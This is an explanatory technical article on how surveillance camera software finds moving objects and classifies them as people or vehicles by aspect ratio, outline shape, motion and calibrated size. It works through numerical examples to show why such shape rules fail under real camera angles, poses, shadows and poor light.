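# How surveillance cameras tell people from vehicles, and why shape rules fail outside controlled conditions

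## How a camera system finds a moving object and labels it

Video analytics software analyses camera footage automatically and reports the objects or events in it. *A System for Video Surveillance and Monitoring* (Collins, Lipton and colleagues, 2000) points out that cameras are cheap but people to watch the footage are expensive. Most footage is therefore used only to find out afterwards what happened. Software that raised an alarm during a break-in would be much more useful. To do this, it has to find whatever moves in the picture and then identify it, and on many sites it mainly needs to tell people from vehicles.

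For years, much of that labelling relied on simple geometry, since a standing person is taller than wide and a car usually isn't. How well such a rule works depends on the outline it measures, which the system produces in several processing steps before it assigns a label.

### From frame to alarm

Take a person who crosses a factory yard at two in the morning, in view of a fixed camera. A traditional system turns the pictures into an alarm like this:

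| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | Frames, each a grid of brightness values | The pixels that have changed |
| Grouping | Changed pixels | A blob: a connected patch of moving pixels, treated as one object |
| Boxing | The blob | A bounding box: the smallest upright rectangle around the object, here 30 pixels wide and 80 high |
| Labelling | Blob and box | "Human", with a score such as 0.8 |
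| Tracking | Labelled boxes from successive frames | One numbered object with a path across the yard |
| Rule | Objects, labels, positions, time | An event: a human inside the yard at night |
| Alarm | The event | A message to a guard, a recording, a siren |

In practice labelling and tracking overlap, because the system can label the same object afresh in every frame and keep the commonest answer.

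ONVIF's *Analytics Service Specification* (2025), the industry standard for connecting equipment of this kind, divides the work between an analytics engine and a rule engine. The analytics engine takes in images and produces a "scene description", a list of objects. Each entry can hold an identifying number, a bounding box, a centre of gravity and a set of possible classes with likelihoods, such as vehicle 0.8, car 0.75 and truck 0.3 in one sample entry. The rule engine compares the list with lines and polygons that an operator has drawn over the picture. The standard rules include crossing a line, being inside an area, and staying inside it longer than a set time. A class filter can limit any of these rules to humans.

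The rules work from the list and do not go back to the pixels, so they do not correct a wrong box or label. A wrong label can also change which point on the object a rule checks. In the analytics software of the Swedish camera maker Axis, a human's feet must enter the area, but for a vehicle it is the centre. If a person is labelled a vehicle, the rule therefore checks the person's centre instead of their feet.

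### Separating movement from scenery

Collins and colleagues described VSAM, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon University from 1997 to 1999. The project put 14 cameras around the campus so that one operator could watch the whole area. Most of its processing units handled the first stage, finding movement, by combining two older techniques.

Background subtraction finds moving objects by comparing each frame with a learned image of the empty scene. *Background Subtraction in Real Applications* (Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia, 2019) describes a process that builds a first background image from some training frames, then compares the current frame with the background and updates the background, repeating these two steps for as long as the camera runs. This technique recovers the full shape of an object but is easily disrupted by changes in the light.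 Another technique, frame differencing, compares each frame with the ones just before it. It works well in changing light but tends to find only the edges of things, since the middle of a plain coat looks the same from one frame to the next.

Collins and colleagues used frame differencing to establish that something was moving and background subtraction to fill in its shape. Write Iₙ(x) for the brightness of pixel x in frame n, Bₙ(x) for its stored background brightness and Tₙ(x) for its threshold, the smallest change that counts. A pixel is moving if it differs from both of the last two frames:

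|Iₙ(x) − Iₙ₋₁(x)| > Tₙ(x) and |Iₙ(x) − Iₙ₋₂(x)| > Tₙ(x)

The software groups the moving pixels and draws a box R around each group. Every pixel inside R that differs enough from the background then joins the blob:

bₙ = { x in R : |Iₙ(x) − Bₙ(x)| > Tₙ(x) }

Pixels that are not moving update their own background value and threshold for the next frame:

Bₙ₊₁(x) = α Bₙ(x) + (1 − α) Iₙ(x)

Tₙ₊₁(x) = α Tₙ(x) + (1 − α) · 5 · |Iₙ(x) − Bₙ(x)|

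B and T do not change for moving pixels. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly new values replace old ones. B is a running average of the pixel's brightness, and T settles at about five times the pixel's usual deviation from that average.

This example follows one pixel on a wall at the back of the yard, with brightness measured from 0 to 255 and α set at 0.95. The stored background is 100 and the threshold is 20. In the two frames before the first row, the pixel's brightness was 100 and 101. A dark coat covers the pixel for two frames, though a real coat would cover it for longer.

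| Frame | Brightness | Change from last frame | Change from the one before | Difference from background | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bare wall | 102 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | Background |
| 2, coat arrives | 60 | 42 | 41 | 40.1 | 19.5 | Moving, in the blob |
| 3, coat still there | 62 | 2 | 40 | 38.1 | 19.5 | Fails the motion test, but joins the blob |
| 4, coat gone | 101 | 39 | 41 | 0.9 | 19.5 | Passes the motion test, but stays out of the blob |

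After frame 1, the background becomes 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 102 = 100.1 and the threshold becomes 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 5 × 2 = 19.5. Frames 3 and 4 show why the method needs both frame differencing and the background test. In frame 3, frame differencing alone would leave a gap in the middle of the coat. The background test fills that gap if the coat's edges have put the pixel inside R. In frame 4, frame differencing alone would count a strip of bare wall behind the person as part of the moving object.

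Because the adaptive threshold rises with noise, the system can miss objects at night. On a clean daytime picture, where the pixel usually strays by 2 levels, the threshold settles near 10, and the coat, 40 levels darker than the wall, stands out easily. At night, sensor noise raises the usual deviation to 8 and the threshold to about 40, so the same coat no longer passes. Axis lists a noisy image, fog and poor light among the causes of late or missed detections, and warns that objects can blend into a background of the same colour.

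### How the outline goes wrong

The best-known error happens when a parked car drives away. If the car has been there long enough to become part of the background image, the newly exposed road differs from that image, and plain background subtraction detects a second, car-shaped object where there is none. Collins and colleagues call this a "hole" in the background. Their combined method mostly suppresses the error because nothing in the empty space is moving.

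With these formulas, the camera can still miss a person just after a car leaves. Say the car had brightness 180, the road has 100, and the threshold starts at 10. The stored value is 80 levels too high when the car leaves, and each frame blends five times the remaining error into the threshold. With α at 0.95, the threshold passes 40 on the second frame, peaks near 155, and stays above 40 until about frame 70. At ten frames a second, that leaves about seven seconds in which the dark coat could cross the bay unnoticed.

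A person who stops walking causes the opposite problem. Someone motionless fails the frame test, so the system counts their pixels as background again and the stored image drifts towards the colour of their coat. The VSAM team built a second, prototype method that watches each pixel for about a second after a sudden change. If the brightness settles at a new value, the method stores the stopped object as a layer on top of the background. In their test scene, one car parked, a second stopped in front of it and a person got out, and the method distinguished all three.

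In *Learning Patterns of Activity Using Real-Time Tracking* (2000), Stauffer and Grimson argued that a single running average per pixel fails where objects move slowly, recovers slowly when an object uncovers the background, and cannot represent a pixel that alternates between two normal values, such as leaf and sky. Their system describes each pixel by three to five bell curves, each with its own mean, spread and weight. A new value within 2.5 standard deviations of a curve's mean belongs to that curve, and the most persistent, least variable curves make up the background. When a car stops briefly and leaves, the system usually still has the road's old curve, so it quickly treats the road as background again.

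This improvement does not remove shadows. A moving shadow darkens the ground much as a coat does, and in Stauffer and Grimson's example image the shadows are included in the moving foreground. This changes the shape of the detected object. The aspect ratio of a box is its height divided by its width, so the person in the yard, 80 pixels high and 30 wide, has a ratio of about 2.7. A shadow that reaches 70 pixels to one side makes the box 100 pixels wide and lowers the ratio to 0.8, so the box is wider than it is tall. A headlight beam sweeping across a wall also changes pixels abruptly, though no object is there. Switching a light on or off changes every pixel at once. *Wallflower* (1999), by Toyama, Krumm and colleagues, added a separate check on the whole frame that detects such a jump and swaps in a better background image.

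Grouping introduces errors. Noise breaks a blob into fragments, so software usually tolerates small gaps between moving pixels and discards tiny patches. The right gap depends on how large objects appear, which makes it hard to choose one for a yard where the same person is 200 pixels high near the gate and 40 at the far fence. If the allowed gap is too large, the software joins two people who walk side by side. If each is 30 pixels wide with 10 between them, their common box is 70 wide and 80 high, a height-to-width ratio of 1.1. If the allowed gap is too small, the software splits a vehicle. A car 160 pixels wide and 60 high has a ratio of about 0.4, but if its grey doors match the road, the software may detect only a piece of bonnet and wheel 25 wide and 60 high, whose ratio of 2.4 is close to a single person's.

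Tracking can sometimes separate people who share a blob if they entered the picture separately, because they already have separate histories. The VSAM tracker predicts where each object should be from its last position and speed, then matches the prediction against the new blobs. When two tracked objects end up in one blob, it follows both for a while. But if they keep the same speed and direction, as people walking together do, the tracker by design merges them into one object.

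Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia found that most real applications still used basic or fairly old methods, including the mixture of bell curves. This was partly because newer methods needed too much time and memory, and partly because people in fields such as traffic monitoring did not know of faster alternatives. Roboflow's *motion detection* tool runs a descendant of the mixture method today. Other systems check for motion before running a learned detector, a model trained on labelled images to locate and name objects. Intel's *Motion Detection Use Case* runs such a model only on the parts of the frame where something moves, and the home recorder described in Frigate's *Tuning Motion Detection* also uses motion as a first check. If the motion test in such a system misses a person, the detector never examines that person. Some learned detectors search the whole frame and need no motion stage.

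### Missed detections and false alarms

An error in a blob matters to the user only when it changes what the system reports. A missed detection occurs when the system raises no alarm for an event it was set to watch for. A false alarm occurs when it raises an alarm without such an event. The same mistake can therefore have different effects under different rules. A car mislabeled "human" sets off a false alarm if the rule is "person in the yard at night", but causes no error in the report if the rule covers anything that moves.

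Reducing false detections tends to increase missed ones, and vice versa. To ignore trees in the wind, the VSAM tracker adds up how far an object has travelled and resets the total to zero when it falls below 90 per cent of its highest value, a sign that the object has turned back. It counts an object only after enough frames without a reset. This excludes swaying branches, but also a person pacing in front of a door if each leg takes fewer than the required number of frames. Axis offers a filter for swaying objects and warns that setting it too high may suppress important ones.

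How much each error matters depends on what the labels are for. In perimeter protection, a single miss can defeat the purpose, while frequent false alarms lead guards to ignore the system. Counting traffic or the people in a building tolerates scattered errors better, but an error can persist. ONVIF's occupancy rule adds one for each object that crosses a line inwards and subtracts one for each that crosses outwards. If two people enter as one blob and leave separately, the count stays one too low until the next reset. Labels are also used to search recorded footage. The VSAM prototype kept a log in which a user could pick out particular classes of object and then look for others of similar colour. A search for people would miss anyone the software had labelled a vehicle.

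### Controlled conditions

Stauffer and Grimson wanted a system that would not depend on careful camera placement. A quarter of a century later, the September 2025 edition of the Axis manual gives fairly detailed instructions for placing cameras carefully. The manual is a fair guide to what "controlled conditions" means for this technology: a fixed camera at a known angle, good light, and separate, upright objects of familiar types.

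Background subtraction needs a fixed camera because it compares each pixel with its own past values. If the camera shakes, every edge in the scene appears to move. Axis requires a fixed field of view and an image level with the horizon. According to the manual, objects are hard to classify when the camera looks down from above, and the nearest detection point should be farther away than half the mounting height. For a camera 4 metres up, that means more than 2 metres away, so the line of sight to a person's feet is no steeper than about 63 degrees below the horizontal.

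The manual recommends at least 50 lux across the whole detection area for day-and-night cameras under artificial lighting. A human must fill at least 4 per cent of the image height in perfect conditions, and Axis advises 8 per cent to limit misses. In an image 1,080 pixels high, that is about 43 and 86 pixels.

The remaining requirements concern the objects themselves. They should move for at least two seconds, be wholly visible at some point and not overlap constantly, as cars do in a traffic jam. Humans must be "somewhat upright" on cameras with the older machine-learning software, a condition that Axis drops for its deep-learning models. The software sorts objects into humans and vehicles, and the manual lists human-sized animals and insects on the lens as causes of false alarms. An installer can choose the mounting height and add a lamp, but cannot control whether an intruder walks upright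 or a deer gets through the fence.

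## Sorting objects by shape and size

After the software draws a box around a moving blob, it has to classify the blob, and measuring the box is the method that takes the least computation. One rule labels the blob a person if the box's aspect ratio (height divided by width) is above 1 and a vehicle if it is below 1. This rule correctly classifies both the person in the factory yard, whose ratio is 2.7, and the car, whose ratio is 0.4.

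### Why the aspect ratio is attractive

The rule takes very little computation because the grouping stage has already found the four edges of the box, so each label needs only two subtractions and a division. This mattered when the software was new. Collins and colleagues processed colour pictures of 320 by 240 pixels at ten frames a second on a Pentium II, a desktop processor of the late 1990s, and labelling was only one of its jobs.

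An installer can also see why the rule gave a particular answer. For example, a shrub whose box is 60 pixels wide and 70 high has a height-to-width ratio of 1.17, so it keeps setting off the alarm if the rule classes anything above 1 as a person. Raising the limit to 1.3 stops the shrub from triggering it.

The height-to-width ratio also works on very small objects. If a person is 12 pixels wide and 30 high, and the software misplaces each edge of the box by up to one pixel, the ratio lies between 2.0 and 3.2. With the same error, a car 45 pixels wide and 15 high has a ratio between 0.28 and 0.40, far below the person's. Methods that depend on finding a knee or an elbow have little detail to use at this size, and Collins and colleagues noted that their software could not locate a small figure's joints in real time.

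The height-to-width ratio of the box around an object can be used without measuring the scene. When a person moves to twice the distance from the camera, the box's height and width both halve, so the ratio stays the same. But the ratio doesn't measure size, so a crow upright on a fence post can have the same ratio as a guard. It also depends on the view, since the box around a car driving towards the camera is nearly square.

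### Dispersedness

VSAM's software also measured how ragged the blob's outline was, using a value called dispersedness, which is the perimeter squared, divided by the area. Squaring the perimeter makes the result independent of scale, because doubling an object's height and width in the picture multiplies both the squared perimeter and the area by four. A circle has the lowest possible value, 4π or about 12.6, and notches or protrusions tend to raise it.

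For a plain rectangle, dispersedness depends only on the aspect ratio. Let the rectangle be w wide and rw high. Its perimeter is 2w(r + 1) and its area is rw², so

dispersedness = 4w²(r + 1)² / rw² = 4(r + 1)² / r

A square scores 16. The formula gives the same value for r and 1/r, so turning a rectangle on its side doesn't change its score. An upright box 1.75 metres high and 0.5 wide, roughly the size of a person, has r = 3.5 and scores 23.1. The side of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 high has r = 1/3 and scores 21.3. Dispersedness hardly separates these two boxes, although their aspect ratios differ by a factor of ten.

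People stand out on this measure because they have limbs. The table below uses a crude figure made of rectangles instead of the upright box: a head 0.25 metres square, a trunk 0.5 metres wide and 0.7 high, and two legs 0.15 metres wide and 0.8 high with a gap of 0.2 metres between them. The car now has a strip 2.5 metres long and 0.2 high cut out between its wheels.

| Outline | Perimeter (m) | Area (m²) | Dispersedness |
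|---|---|---|---|
| Person as a plain box | 4.5 | 0.88 | 23.1 |
| Person with head, trunk and separate legs | 6.1 | 0.65 | 57.0 |
| The same person with the gap between the legs filled | 4.5 | 0.81 | 24.9 |
| Car side as a plain box | 12.0 | 6.75 | 21.3 |
| Car side with the space between the wheels cut out | 12.4 | 6.25 | 24.6 |

The person's higher score comes almost entirely from the gap between the legs. At Axis's minimum height for a person, about 43 pixels, a gap of 0.2 metres is about five pixels across. Blur, or a smoothing step that closes small holes in the blob, can fill it, and the figure then scores 24.9, almost the same as the car. The gap also closes briefly in every stride as one leg passes the other, so a walker's score rises and falls even in a sharp picture.

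Noise causes the opposite error. The car at 45 by 15 pixels has a perimeter of 120 and an area of 675. If noise removes 15 separate pixels along its edge, about one in eight, each missing pixel adds two to the perimeter and subtracts one from the area. The score rises from 21.3 to 34.1, closer to a person's. Smoothing the outline repairs this, but it also closes the gap between a distant person's legs.

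### Voting over many frames

Because a single frame can mislead, the software can label an object repeatedly over time. In *Moving target classification and tracking from real-time video*, Lipton, Fujiyoshi and Patil (1998) sorted moving objects into humans, vehicles and background clutter, and required each object's label to be consistent over time. Lipton and Fujiyoshi also worked on VSAM, whose software kept the most common label for each tracked object.

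Taking a majority vote over several frames helps when an outline flickers, but not when the cause of error lasts, such as a long shadow that widens a person's bounding box for the whole walk across the yard. Suppose there are two classes, and each frame's label is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other frames. The majority of nine frames is then right 98 per cent of the time, and at VSAM's ten frames a second, collecting those votes takes just under a second. If something about the object makes the label right in only 40 per cent of frames, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so voting over nine frames improves accuracy less than nine independent votes would.

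Voting also delays classification. In *Classification of Moving Targets Based on Motion and Appearance*, Bogomolov, Dror and colleagues collected labels for three seconds before deciding. A person walks about four metres in that time, which may be most of the distance between a fence and a door.

### VSAM's network and its scores

VSAM used a small neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples how to weigh its inputs, instead of limits set by hand. The network had four inputs: the blob's dispersedness, its area in pixels, the aspect ratio of its box and the camera's zoom setting. These fed 16 intermediate units, which fed three outputs for human, human group and vehicle.

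The VSAM team trained the network on blobs with known labels. For a human, the target was 1 on the "human" output and 0 on the other two, and for something like a swaying tree it was 0 on all three. Backpropagation adjusted the weights to bring the outputs closer to these targets. After training, the software chose the class with the highest output, or rejected the blob if no output passed a threshold.

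The zoom input helps the network interpret area, because a person covers four times as many pixels when the camera doubles its magnification. But the network has no input for distance. In the factory yard, a person near the gate is 200 pixels high and about 75 wide, so the box covers 15,000 pixels. A car at the far fence, where a person is only 40 pixels high, has a box of about 80 by 30, or 2,400 pixels. Area is a good clue only where most objects are at similar distances from the camera. Several VSAM cameras stood on the roofs of campus buildings, where similar distances are more likely than at a gate.

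The team trained a separate network for each camera. Collins and colleagues reported these results, which include the voting over frames. The error counts are calculated from their percentages.

| Kind of object | Samples | Labelled correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 430 | 99.5% | 2 |
| Human group | 96 | 88.5% | 11 |
| Vehicle | 508 | 99.4% | 3 |
| Clutter, such as moving branches | 48 | 64.5% | 17 |
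| All | 1,082 | 96.9% | 33 |

The overall score of 96.9 per cent depends heavily on the mix of samples. Clutter makes up 4 per cent of them but causes half the errors, and a camera facing trees on a windy night may see far more clutter than people. If 100 pieces of clutter reached the network, it would label about 35 of them as people, groups or vehicles, and many of those would reach a guard as false alarms. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 48 clutter samples, and the true share of clutter that the network rejects could plausibly be anywhere from a half to three quarters.

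Each network was trained on a single camera, so the table shows how well a network does on a view it has learned, which is easier than a new one. A network trained on a roof camera might learn that a blob of 300 pixels is usually a person, but a person seen by the gate camera might cover 15,000 pixels. The scores therefore give no estimate for a new camera until someone has labelled a set of blobs from it and trained another network.

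Collins and colleagues also do not state whether they tested the networks on blobs from the training set. If blobs from the same car appeared in both training and testing, the network only needed to recognise that car again. Bogomolov and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their examples by object, so that all frames of one car or dog went into either training or testing.

VSAM used a second classifier for finer distinctions, such as van or truck. It took 11 measurements of each blob, including its area, width, height and several numbers describing how its pixels spread out from the centre. The software compared these with about 2,000 labelled examples and chose the most common label among the ten most similar. The team also trained it to recognise UPS vans and police cars. The combined system, which included a part that identified colours, was about 90 per cent accurate in sun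 and cloud. It did not work well in rain or snow, or in the early morning and late evening, mainly because the colours changed.

### Measuring in metres

If the software knows how far away an object is, it can work out the object's real size. This requires calibration, which tells the software how image size relates to real size at each place in the scene. For a camera that looks nearly level at the object, the calculation is

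real size = size in pixels × distance / focal length in pixels

where the focal length describes how strongly the lens magnifies. VSAM estimated the distance by drawing a line from the camera through the middle of the box's bottom edge and finding where it met a map of the terrain. This assumes that the bottom of the box is where the object touches the ground.

Collins and colleagues then applied a rule with fixed limits, and found that it worked surprisingly well, though they gave no score for it:

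| Width (m) | Height (m) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Human |
| 1.1 to 2.2 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Human group |
| 2.2 to 20 | 0.7 to 4.5 | Vehicle |
| Anything else | Anything else | Reject |

To compare this with the aspect ratio, suppose the person in the yard is 1.8 metres tall and stands 22.5 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At that distance, each pixel covers 2.25 centimetres. The next table applies both rules to boxes from the yard, all at the same distance.

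| What is there | Box, width × height (pixels) | Ratio | Label if the limit is 1 | Size (m) | Label by VSAM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30 × 80 | 2.7 | Person | 0.7 × 1.8 | Human |
| Two people side by side | 70 × 80 | 1.1 | Person | 1.6 × 1.8 | Human group |
| One person with a long shadow | 100 × 80 | 0.8 | Vehicle | 2.25 × 1.8 | Vehicle |
| Whole car | 160 × 60 | 0.4 | Vehicle | 3.6 × 1.4 | Vehicle |
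| Piece of a car | 25 × 60 | 2.4 | Person | 0.6 × 1.4 | Human |

The rule in metres correctly classifies the pair as a group, and it rejects a crow 0.3 metres high, which the ratio might pass as a person. Like the ratio, it gets the shadow and the piece of car wrong, because converting a wrong box to metres doesn't correct it. Its size limits also let a large dog, one metre long and 0.7 metres high, count as a human. A cyclist seen from the side, about 1.8 metres long and high, counts as a group, and so does a car facing the camera, which is about 1.8 metres wide.

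The distance estimate adds another source of error. To test it, the VSAM team had a person carry a reflector twice around a car park while a laser instrument tracked the reflector's position. The spread of the camera's errors was about 0.6 metres in the worst direction and 0.25 metres in the best. At 50 metres, an error of 0.6 metres changes the calculated size by about 1 per cent, which rarely matters. But the errors grew large where parked cars hid the walker's feet.

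When the bottom of an object is hidden, the system overestimates its distance and therefore its size. If a camera is 4 metres above level ground and a car bonnet hides the lowest 0.8 metres of a person, the line from the camera through the lowest visible point meets the ground behind the person. The system takes that spot as the person's position. The estimated distance is 4 / (4 − 0.8), or 1.25 times the true one, and the calculated width grows by the same factor. A person carrying a bag, with a combined width of 0.9 metres, therefore measures 1.13 metres, and the system labels them a "group".

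Raising the camera reduces this error. With the camera 10 metres up, the same bonnet adds less than 9 per cent to the distance. But a higher camera also shows people more from above, which changes their shape in the picture.

### Legs swing, car bodies do not

Movement within the blob gives another clue. A car's body keeps its shape as it drives past, while a walker's legs and arms move differently from the trunk. To measure this, VSAM's software estimated the motion v(x) of every pixel x in the blob and subtracted d, the motion of the blob as a whole. The remainder is the residual flow, and its average size over the blob indicates how far the object is from being rigid:

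r(x) = v(x) − d

A = sum of |r(x)| over the blob / number of pixels in the blob

Suppose a walker moves 2 pixels per frame. The head and trunk, which make up three fifths of the blob, move at that speed. One leg, a fifth of the blob, swings forward at 5 pixels per frame, and the other, also a fifth, stands still. The residuals are 0, 3 and 2 pixels, so A is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.0. When a car crosses the picture at a steady speed, every part moves at the same rate, so A is close to zero.

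Collins and colleagues plotted A over time for one person and one car. The person's A was higher in every frame and rose and fell with their steps, so the rhythm is another sign of walking.

However, a rigid object can also produce residual flow. As a car approaches, its image grows, so the edges move away from the centre. If the car is 25 metres away and approaches at 5 metres per second, its image grows by about 2 per cent per frame at ten frames a second. For an image 100 pixels wide and 80 high, that gives an average residual of about 0.7 pixels, not far below the walker's 1.0. The car's residual lacks the rhythm of the walker's, but detecting that rhythm takes video of several steps. The cue also works only if the legs cover enough pixels for their motion to be measured separately.

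Bogomolov and colleagues tested how much motion adds to shape. Their shape classifier saw only silhouettes, each scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, so it had no information about the object's size. The motion classifier followed changes in the outline over 24 frames, such as the angle between the legs and the tilt of an ellipse fitted to the blob. A combined classifier used both. They had more than 100 video sequences from different outdoor scenes, and these were the shares of each class that the classifiers labelled correctly:

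| Classifier | Vehicles | Animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion only | 80.0% | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| Shape only | 81.9% | 65.0% | 98.0% |
| Both | 95.8% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

Using shape alone, the classifier recognised humans almost perfectly but mistook nearly one vehicle in five for an animal or a human. Adding motion removed most of those errors. Because the team never used the same object for both training and testing, these scores are better evidence than VSAM's of performance on unfamiliar objects. The test was small, though, and the animals were mainly dogs and cats. A score of 96.4 per cent could mean 27 correct answers out of 28.

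Cyclists were harder to identify. In a test that included them, accuracy was 55.7 per cent using motion alone, 65 per cent using shape alone and 92 per cent using both. Bogomolov and colleagues suggested that the difficulty arose because a cyclist riding straight towards the camera looks much like someone walking.

### The ratio as a filter after a neural detector

Many current systems take the label from a learned detector and use the height-to-width ratio only to check the result. A user contributed such a check to Shinobi, an open-source video recorder, in *Filter on the aspect ratio of the object H/W*. The user wanted to remove false detections of people and suggested a minimum ratio of 1.5, because real people tend to be much taller than they are wide. At that ratio, a person 1.75 metres tall passes if the box is no more than 1.17 metres wide, which is close to VSAM's limit of 1.1 metres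 for a single human.

Frigate, the home recorder, lets the user set minimum and maximum ratios and areas for each type of object. It divides width by height, so Shinobi's lower limit of 1.5 corresponds to an upper limit of about 0.67 in Frigate. Copying 1.5 into Frigate as the maximum would let through boxes up to 1.5 times as wide as they are high, while using it as the minimum would remove every upright person.

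This kind of filter can remove false alarms but cannot recover people the detector missed. Suppose that over a month a detector reports 100 real people and also mistakes 40 shrubs and shadows for people, and that the limit of 1.5 removes 30 of the false reports and 5 of the real people. The guard then gets 105 reports instead of 140, and 10 of them are false. In a yard at night, losing those five people may matter more than removing the 30 false alarms. The five are also unlikely to be a random sample, because the filter removes people whose boxes are wide, such as those who are crouching.

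The old rule would have classified such a person as a vehicle, but an alarm set for anything that moved would still have gone off. A filter instead discards the detection, so an alarm that depends on it does not go off. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), the international standard for testing such systems, has separate tests for intrusion detection and object classification. A badly chosen ratio limit could lower the score on either.

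## How camera angle, pose and partial views defeat the shape rule

The aspect-ratio rule works best when the camera sees people and cars from the side, at about their own height. Security cameras rarely have that view, because installers mount them high to keep them out of reach and to stop parked cars from hiding people's feet. A high camera also sees the top of an object, which appears above its front in the picture and makes the box taller. The effect is much larger for cars than for people, because a car's top covers several square metres and a person's is very small.

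### Height, length and the look-down angle

The look-down angle θ is the angle below the horizontal at which the camera sees an object, so the camera is level with the object at 0 degrees and directly overhead at 90 degrees. The calculation is simplest if the camera is so far away that its lines of sight to all parts of the object are nearly parallel. Carter makes the same simplification in work on measuring how people walk, and expects it to hold when the person is far enough from the camera.

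Treat the object as an upright box with height H, width W across the view and length L along the line of sight. As the camera rises, the front of the box shrinks in the picture to H cos θ, and the top appears above it as a strip L sin θ high. Together they give

apparent height = H cos θ + L sin θ

aspect ratio = (H cos θ + L sin θ) / W

A car 1.5 metres high, 1.8 wide and 4.5 long, driving towards a camera that looks down at 30 degrees, has an apparent height of about 3.55 metres (1.3 + 2.25) and a height-to-width ratio of 2.0. The table compares it with the same car seen from the side and with a person 1.75 metres high, 0.5 wide and 0.3 deep.

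| Look-down angle | Person facing the camera | Car driving towards the camera | Car crossing the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 4° | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 16° | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| 30° | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 45° | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| 55° | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| 63° | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.51 |
| 75° | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.40 |

The approaching car's box becomes taller than it is wide when the camera looks down at about 4 degrees, so a rule with its limit at 1 classifies the car as a person. The car's height-to-width ratio passes 1.5, the limit suggested for the Shinobi recorder, at about 16 degrees. The person's ratio hardly changes up to 30 degrees because a thin body adds little length. Setting the two formulas equal gives tan θ = 1.4, so the ratios match near 55 degrees. Beyond that, the car's ratio is higher than the person's, so no limit can work. Directly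 overhead, the person's box is wider than it is tall.

Raising the limit to 2.5 would separate these two boxes up to about 53 degrees. But a person walking across the picture has a box 0.8 metres wide in mid-stride, which gives a ratio of only 2.2 even in a level view, so the higher limit would stop the rule from classifying them as a person.

The car that crosses the view never has a height-to-width ratio above 0.52, so the error depends on which way the car is heading. At a look-down angle of 30 degrees, a car that drives straight at the camera and then turns until it crosses the view goes from a ratio of 2.0 to 0.49, dropping below 1 after turning about 28 degrees. If the software classifies the car by voting over many frames, the result could therefore depend on how long the car spent on each part of its route.

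### Real cars and nearby cameras

Treating a saloon car as a box overstates how much of it the camera sees, because the roof ends well before the rear bumper. The error still occurs with a more realistic shape, but at steeper camera angles. If the roof ends 3.5 metres behind the front bumper and the boot is 1 metre high, the car passes a ratio of 1 at about 5 degrees instead of 4, and 1.5 at about 22 degrees instead of 16.

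Assuming parallel lines of sight is less accurate when the camera is close. The rear of a nearby car is noticeably farther away than the front, so it looks smaller, and the camera sees it at a shallower angle. With full perspective and a camera 4 metres up, an approaching car's ratio reaches 1 when its front bumper is about 33 metres away. The ratio is only about 1.15 at 14 metres and is below 1.5 even at 5 metres. With a camera 10 metres up, it reaches 1 at more than 100 metres and 1.5 at roughly 25 metres.

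A limit of 1.5 could therefore work for approaching cars on a low camera in the factory yard but fail on a roof camera.

### Crouching, lying and cycling

Measuring objects in metres doesn't solve the problem either. The next table shows the results of VSAM's rule and the ratio for more difficult objects at two look-down angles, using the apparent height from the formula above as the measured height.

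| Object | Height × width × length along the view (m) | Ratio, level | Ratio, 30° | Metre rule, level | Metre rule, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crouching, side view | 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Human | Human |
| Person crawling across the view | 0.6 × 1.3 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Group | Group |
| Person lying across the view | 0.3 × 1.75 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Rejected | Group |
| Person lying in line with the view | 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.75 | 0.6 | 2.3 | Rejected | Human |
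| Cyclist crossing the view | 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Group | Group |
| Car driving towards the camera | 1.5 × 1.8 × 4.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Group | Rejected |

Labelling a crawling person a "group" matters little, since an alarm for people would presumably include groups. Rejection is worse because it sets off no alarm for people or vehicles. The person lying across the view is 0.3 metres high, below the rule's minimum of 0.5, and stays below it until the look-down angle reaches about 28 degrees. Even at 30 degrees, the measured height is 0.51 metres, only one centimetre above the minimum. The person could be someone who has collapsed, or an intruder lying flat while a patrol passes.

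At camera angles of about 13 degrees or more, the rule also rejects the approaching car. Its apparent height then exceeds 2.5 metres, which is too tall for a group, while its width of 1.8 metres is too narrow for a vehicle. Correcting the height by treating the top of the box as the top of a flat upright object doesn't help, because at 30 degrees it gives a height of 4.1 metres.

### Calibration with two fence poles

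The rule in metres needs a calibrated camera. VSAM's team used surveyed landmarks for this. Commercial software asks for much less, and the procedure in the manual from Axis is simple:

1. The installer finds two objects of the same known height that stand on the ground at different distances, such as 2-metre fence poles.
2. They draw a vertical bar over each one in the picture and adjust its length to match.
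3. They enter the real height, here 200 centimetres.
4. The software calculates the size of other objects from these two references.

The geometry is easiest to see with a level camera over flat ground. If the camera is C metres up and has a focal length of f pixels, an object H metres tall at distance d covers fH/d pixels, and its foot appears fC/d rows below the horizon. Dividing one by the other removes the distance:

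height in pixels / rows below the horizon = H / C

In this example, a camera 4 metres up has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the horizon is at row 540 of its 1,080-row picture. A 2-metre pole 10 metres away is 200 pixels tall, with its foot at row 940. At 40 metres, the same pole is 50 pixels tall, with its foot at row 640. At both distances, its height in pixels is half the number of rows between its foot and the horizon. An object in a box 30 pixels high is therefore 0.6 metres tall if the bottom of the box is at row 740, and is probably a dog or a fox. If the bottom of the box is at row 600, the object is 2 metres tall.

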